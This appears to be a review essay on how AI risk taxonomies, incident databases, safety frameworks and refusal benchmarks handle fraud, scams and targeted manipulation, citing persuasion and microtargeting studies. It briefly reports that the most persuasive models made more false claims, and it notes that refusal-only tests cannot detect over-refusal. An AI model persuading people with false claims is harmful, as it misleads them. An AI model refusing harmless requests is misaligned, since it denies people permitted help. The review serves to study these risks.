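Researchers have since built simulations of real individuals. Park and colleagues, in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and had a model answer survey questions as each person would. The model reproduced the participants' answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own two weeks later.

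*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng et al., 2025) ran a harder test and got a much weaker result. It used detailed earlier survey data to simulate members of an American panel, then compared the simulations with the real people in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's answers and those of their simulation averaged about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Stable opinions seem easier to predict than reactions to something new, and scams depend on those reactions.

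Both teams had the cooperation of the people they simulated, and a scammer would usually have less data. Some research avoids this problem by using no human participants. In a case study in *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025), one language model writes a spear-phishing email to a professor with a grant application under review, and another plays the professor. This setup makes the manipulator's reasoning precise, but it can't show whether a real professor would click.

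### Election messages and personal data

In the election version of the simulation argument, a campaign sends each voter the message that worked best on a simulation of that voter. Weidinger and colleagues thought this would strengthen microtargeting (sending different messages to narrow groups of voters) and so threaten people's autonomy and public debate.

Most experiments have tested the simpler question of whether a model is more persuasive when it is given a few facts about its audience. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold short online debates with either a human or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic demographic data about the participant, such as age. The odds that participants moved towards their opponent's view were 81.2% higher when they debated GPT-4 with this data than when they debated a human.

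That figure combines the effect of arguing with GPT-4 instead of a human and the effect of giving GPT-4 personal data. In the earlier working paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 without the data had no significant advantage over humans (p = 0.31), but this doesn't show that the data made the difference. Testing that requires comparing GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it. Salvi and colleagues first reported a significant difference in that comparison (p = 0.04), then found a calculation error. According to their *Author Correction* (2026), the data raised the odds by 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (p = 0.07), so it may have helped a lot or not at all.

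In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 19 models, 707 political issues and 76,977 people, a sample large enough to measure smaller effects. Training models specifically to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Personalisation mattered less than either. The most persuasive models persuaded by packing their arguments with information, and they also made more false claims.

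The two results conflict less than they seem to. The 81.2% figure comes from comparing a model with a human, while Hackenburg and colleagues compared ways of making models more persuasive. The debate experiment's corrected results are also compatible with a small effect of personal data. If a model already has a strong, fact-filled general argument, knowing the listener's age may add little.

Personalisation can also fail because the model represents its audience inaccurately. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found no advantage when GPT-4 tailored political messages to people's attributes, even when it was given more of them. One of their explanations was that GPT-4 inaccurately represented what narrow demographic groups believe. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they stressed that studies with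 better models or methods might still find an effect. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two experiments on charity appeals. Correct personalisation raised donations in only one of them, while appeals tailored to the wrong person did worse than generic ones in both.

These experiments cast doubt on the election scenario, at least for campaigns that know only basic facts about voters. They are weaker evidence about fraud, because fraudsters use personal details to make a message look genuine. An employee who receives an email naming a real colleague and a real project may only have to believe that it came from work, whereas a voter who receives a message about the closure of the local hospital still has to be persuaded by its argument.

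## How later taxonomies took up the category

Later researchers kept DeepMind's fraud category but disagreed about what belonged in it. The clearest case of direct borrowing is the AI Risk Repository, a public database run by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) started from the 2022 paper and published each round of changes they made to it.

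### How the MIT repository revised the list

Slattery and colleagues gathered 74 documents that classify AI risks and extracted 1,725 risks from them. Different authors often used one name for several risks, or several names for one, so the team wanted a common scheme. They built it with a method called "best fit" framework synthesis:

1. Choose an existing framework that roughly suits the purpose.
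2. Try to file the collected risks under its categories.
3. Look for common themes among the risks that don't fit, then add, merge or rename categories.
4. Repeat until the categories can hold all the relevant risks.

They chose the 2022 paper because its categories were unusually comprehensive and because it and its companion papers were among the most cited in their review. One author classified the risks in three rounds of 100, 100 and 577, and the team revised the scheme after each round. The database has since more than doubled.

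| Version | Entries under malicious use |
|---|---|
| 2022 paper | Disinformation; code for cyber attacks; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation; surveillance and censorship |
| After the first round | Disinformation and manipulation at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
| Final version | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |

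The fraud category kept its name almost unchanged while the entries around it merged or grew. This is weaker evidence for the category than it looks, because a method that starts with a fraud category and changes only what doesn't fit will tend to keep it. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their starting framework acts as a "lens" on everything they classify.

The repository drops the labels "observed" and "anticipated" and uses a second scheme to record who or what causes each risk, whether the risk is caused intentionally, and at what stage it arises. Authors attribute 81% of the risks filed under fraud to humans, and describe 82% as intentional and 94% as arising after a company has released the system. The repository doesn't record how likely or severe any risk is.

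The fraud category holds about 5% of the risks, or roughly 80, drawn from 27 of the 74 documents. Three of those 27 are papers led by Weidinger. The other two kinds of malicious use appear in more of the documents, with disinformation and surveillance in 51% and cyberattacks and weapons in 60%.

### What the wider category includes

The final definition covers the use of AI "to gain a personal advantage over others". Its examples are cheating, fraud, scams, blackmail, targeted manipulation, plagiarism, impersonation for money, and humiliating or sexual imagery. The DeepMind entry does not include blackmail or such imagery.

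Exam cheating fits a category defined by personal advantage better than it fit the 2021 version, since a student who submits a machine-written essay does gain something over other students. Sexual imagery made purely to humiliate an ex-partner fits poorly. It also harms people differently from a scam, which fails once the victim realises that the message is fake. Slattery and colleagues note that someone can lose their job or friends over a fake sexual image even after everybody knows it is fake. Teaching people to spot fakes would therefore help against scams but do little about these images.

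The category's name still includes manipulation, but the repository's longer description hardly discusses political persuasion. Microtargeting, which the 2021 report discussed under fraud, is in the description of disinformation, surveillance and influence. That description also covers phishing tailored to one recipient, including phishing in the cloned voice of a loved one. But the fraud description includes a scammer who trains a model on someone's speech and poses as a trusted contact to ask for money. The two descriptions overlap almost completely when the phishing message asks for money.

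The team filed each risk under the single most relevant category, usually on one reviewer's judgement. They have not yet tested whether outsiders would file the risks the same way.

The numbering of the subdomains varies between sources. Fraud is 4.3 and cyberattacks are 4.2 in the published paper, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* page reverses them. Combining datasets by number alone could therefore put scams in the category for cyberattacks and weapons.

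### Counting real incidents

Researchers can also use the MIT scheme to compare the risks emphasised in taxonomies with the harms people report. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reported harms involving AI. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, introduced a tool that uses a language model to sort the database's reports, and the database now displays automatic classifications under the MIT scheme.

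| Count | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | All malicious use | Fraud's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database page | 193 | 283 | 68% |
| MIT incident tracker | 329 | 426 | 77% |

The second row comes from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*. The two counts may date from different times, but fraud makes up a large majority of both. Taxonomies mention it less than any other malicious use, even though incident reports mention it most. This may be justified. A single biological attack could matter more than thousands of scams, so a taxonomy doesn't have to list risks in proportion to how often they occur.

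But the reports are a poor guide to the fraud that DeepMind described, which used only text. Systems that make video, voices or images account for around half of all reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, and the most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos. Journalists can easily find and show a fake video of a celebrity recommending an investment, but a romance scammer who polishes messages with a chatbot leaves them much less to report.

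The database's editors also group incidents themselves. Their roundup for May to July 2026 lists 27 incidents under scams, impersonation and fraud, and 25 under political and civic influence operations (AI Incident Database, 2026). The scam group covers faked or cloned people, fraudulent investment promotions and the infrastructure behind scams. Incidents also vary widely in scale, since one entry could describe a single phone call or an operation with thousands of victims.

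Fraud's share of reported incidents has risen every year since 2022. This could mean more fraud, more press interest in deepfakes, or fewer reports of other problems. The share of incidents caused by a system's lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021, so the combined share of all other incidents has risen.

Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Time that global reporting captures only "a fraction" of the harm people experience. Journalists cover some incidents, and people submit only some of those to the database. In a 2025 roundup, the editors called their archive a "lagging indicator" (AI Incident Database (2025)). The automatic sorting is another source of error. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* page describes spot-checks of the classifications but no systematic validation so far, and recommends treating trends as indicative.

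### Where DeepMind moved manipulation

DeepMind's researchers revised their own list in 2023, this time to find out which risks anybody had a way of testing. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, included images, audio and video as well as text. Fraud remained a malicious use, now defined as "facilitating fraud, cheating, forgery, and impersonation scams". Targeted manipulation left the entry, and its parts went to two places:

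- Manipulating public opinion joined disinformation campaigns under "influence operations", which is also a malicious use.
- Exploiting a user's trust, or nudging or coercing users to act against their will, became "persuasion and manipulation", in a new area for harms to human autonomy and integrity.

This mostly separates scams from persuasion, which the 2021 entry had combined. But a romance scam still falls under both fraud and manipulation, since the scammer exploits trust built over weeks to commit fraud.

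The new area also includes using someone's identity or likeness without consent. An impersonation scam can therefore have two victims, the person who loses money and the person whose identity the scammer used. The 2021 entry was almost entirely about the person who loses money.

The 2023 taxonomy marks each example as real or hypothetical, and for fraud it cites real reports of scammers who imitated a trusted person's voice. These cases don't show whether the 2021 prediction was right, because that prediction was about text, not speech.

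### One scam in three schemes

Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, instead separated tactics (what somebody does with or to an AI system) from goals (what that person hopes to achieve). They classed impersonation as a tactic and "Scam & Fraud" as a goal, alongside opinion manipulation, profit, harassment and reach.

According to McKay's *Google Research Highlights Generative AI Misuse Tactics*, Marchal and colleagues applied their taxonomy to nearly 200 media reports of misuse from January 2023 to March 2024. The most common tactics involved human likenesses, such as impersonating real people or inventing fake ones. Marchal and colleagues called recurring combinations of tactics "strategies". A Google DeepMind (2024) diagram links the goal of scam and fraud to celebrity scam advertisements and phishing.

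Suppose a scammer writes to Susan, pretending to be her nephew, and asks for money. The table also shows two variations. In one, the scammer uses the nephew's cloned voice. In the other, the fake nephew urges her to vote for a candidate as part of a large campaign.

| Scheme | Text asking for money | Cloned voice asking for money | Text asking for a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT repository | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | The descriptions of fraud and of disinformation both fit | Disinformation and influence, or targeted manipulation |
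| DeepMind, 2023 | Fraud, and misuse of the nephew's identity | The same | Influence operations, and misuse of the nephew's identity |
| Marchal and colleagues | Impersonation, for scam and fraud | Impersonation, for scam and fraud | Impersonation, for opinion manipulation |

Marchal and colleagues' scheme handles the variations most easily. The tactic is impersonation in all of them, and only the goal changes when the scammer wants a vote instead of money. This separation helps in choosing a remedy. A tool that detects cloned voices works against impersonation whether the scammer wants money or a vote, and a bank's delay on large transfers works against fraud even when no one is impersonated. The drawback is that the scheme requires knowing the goal. An AI company that sees only a request for a friendly message in a nephew's style can identify only a possible tactic.

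### Manipulation as a severe risk

AI companies and regulators also keep much shorter lists of severe risks, which they use to decide when a model needs extra testing or safeguards. In the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, harmful manipulation is one of four risks that signatories must assess for the most advanced models. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, and loss of human control. The code describes manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions, so a scam against one ordinary person falls well short of it.

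Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. It set the threshold at a model that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Persuasion had been one of four categories in the first version, from December 2023. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through rules for how its models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

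In those versions, none of these three documents listed ordinary fraud as a separate severe risk. Companies mostly handle it through usage policies and account bans, as in the scam investigations that OpenAI and Anthropic have published. This makes some sense, because a list meant for catastrophes would stop being useful if it included every common crime.

Still, the harm from fraud is spread across many separate losses. The average loss in AI-related complaints to the FBI for 2025 was about $40,000, which would not look severe on the scale of these frameworks. Companies that follow the EU code are also expected to look for severe risks beyond the four it lists, so a company could in principle treat automated mass fraud as one.

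### What a refusal test measures

Researchers have also turned categories like these into tests. *Do-Not-Answer* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) collects instructions that a responsible model should not follow and reports how six language models responded to them. The instructions' main risk areas include malicious uses, information hazards, discrimination and toxicity, and harms from interaction with chatbots. These match areas in the DeepMind report so closely that Wang and colleagues probably started from it.

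*Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that 243 of the dataset's 939 prompts concern malicious uses. Each response falls into one of six classes: the model declines, disputes the premise, presents two perspectives, answers cautiously with a disclaimer, states that it lacks the knowledge to answer, or follows the instruction. The separate class for lack of knowledge is useful because a model that can't help with a crime wouldn't necessarily refuse if it could.

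A test like this measures whether a model declines recognisably harmful requests. Such refusals have some value, since a criminal who has to disguise every request or find another model loses time. But if a gang sent a model 1,000 requests, of which 50 openly mentioned a scam and the rest asked for translations and friendlier wording, a model that refused 98% of the open requests would stop 49 and help with the other 951. The workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT largely for such polishing and translation.

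A dataset made up only of prompts that deserve refusal also can't show whether a model refuses too much. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score, even though it would be useless to Susan's real nephew. Testing for this requires harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, such as a request for a birthday message from a relative.

Refusal tests also don't measure what happens after a model complies. Weidinger and colleagues proposed in 2023 that evaluators examine three layers: what a system can do, how people respond to it, and what it does to society. For scams, a refusal test belongs to the first layer, an experiment that counts clicks on phishing emails to the second, and a study of whether total fraud losses rise to the third. They reviewed the tests available in October 2023 and found that most covered only the first layer and 75% assessed text. They found four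 for audio and none for video, although their own example of fraud involved a cloned voice.

Other benchmarks have no separate fraud category. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, put fraud under non-violent crimes, one of twelve hazard categories in version 1.0 of its AILuminate benchmark. A model could score well in that category despite poor results on scams if it did well on the other crimes. A category can also easily disappear when one scheme is translated into another. Slattery and colleagues filed nothing from the two MLCommons papers in their review under fraud.

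### The objection that the categories are too broad

Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards*, argued that broad taxonomies and standard benchmarks are not enough to assess a particular use of a model, because whether a risk leads to harm depends on who uses the model, for what, and who could be hurt. They proposed writing a short "risk card" for each risk, listing the people it may harm, the conditions under which the harm occurs, and sample prompts and outputs. Assessors would choose the relevant cards for each system.

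The objection is easy to see with fraud. A bank's customer service chatbot and a general writing assistant could both have "fraud" on their risk lists. The bank has to worry about a criminal persuading the chatbot to reveal account details or reset a password, while the writing assistant's developer has to worry about people using it to write fluent phishing emails. Assessors would learn almost nothing about one risk from a test for the other.

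Weidinger and colleagues could reasonably reply that they set out to map the risks of language models, not to assess a particular product. A broad list is still useful for reminding people what to investigate. Risk cards don't replace such a list, since each card records where its risk belongs in existing taxonomies.

The reply is less convincing when people use the taxonomy as a checklist. Slattery and colleagues recommend that companies go through their 24 subdomains during design reviews, so that they consider every kind of risk before release. A company could test whether its image generator refuses to make fake bank documents, tick off "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", and never check whether it makes sexual images of real people.
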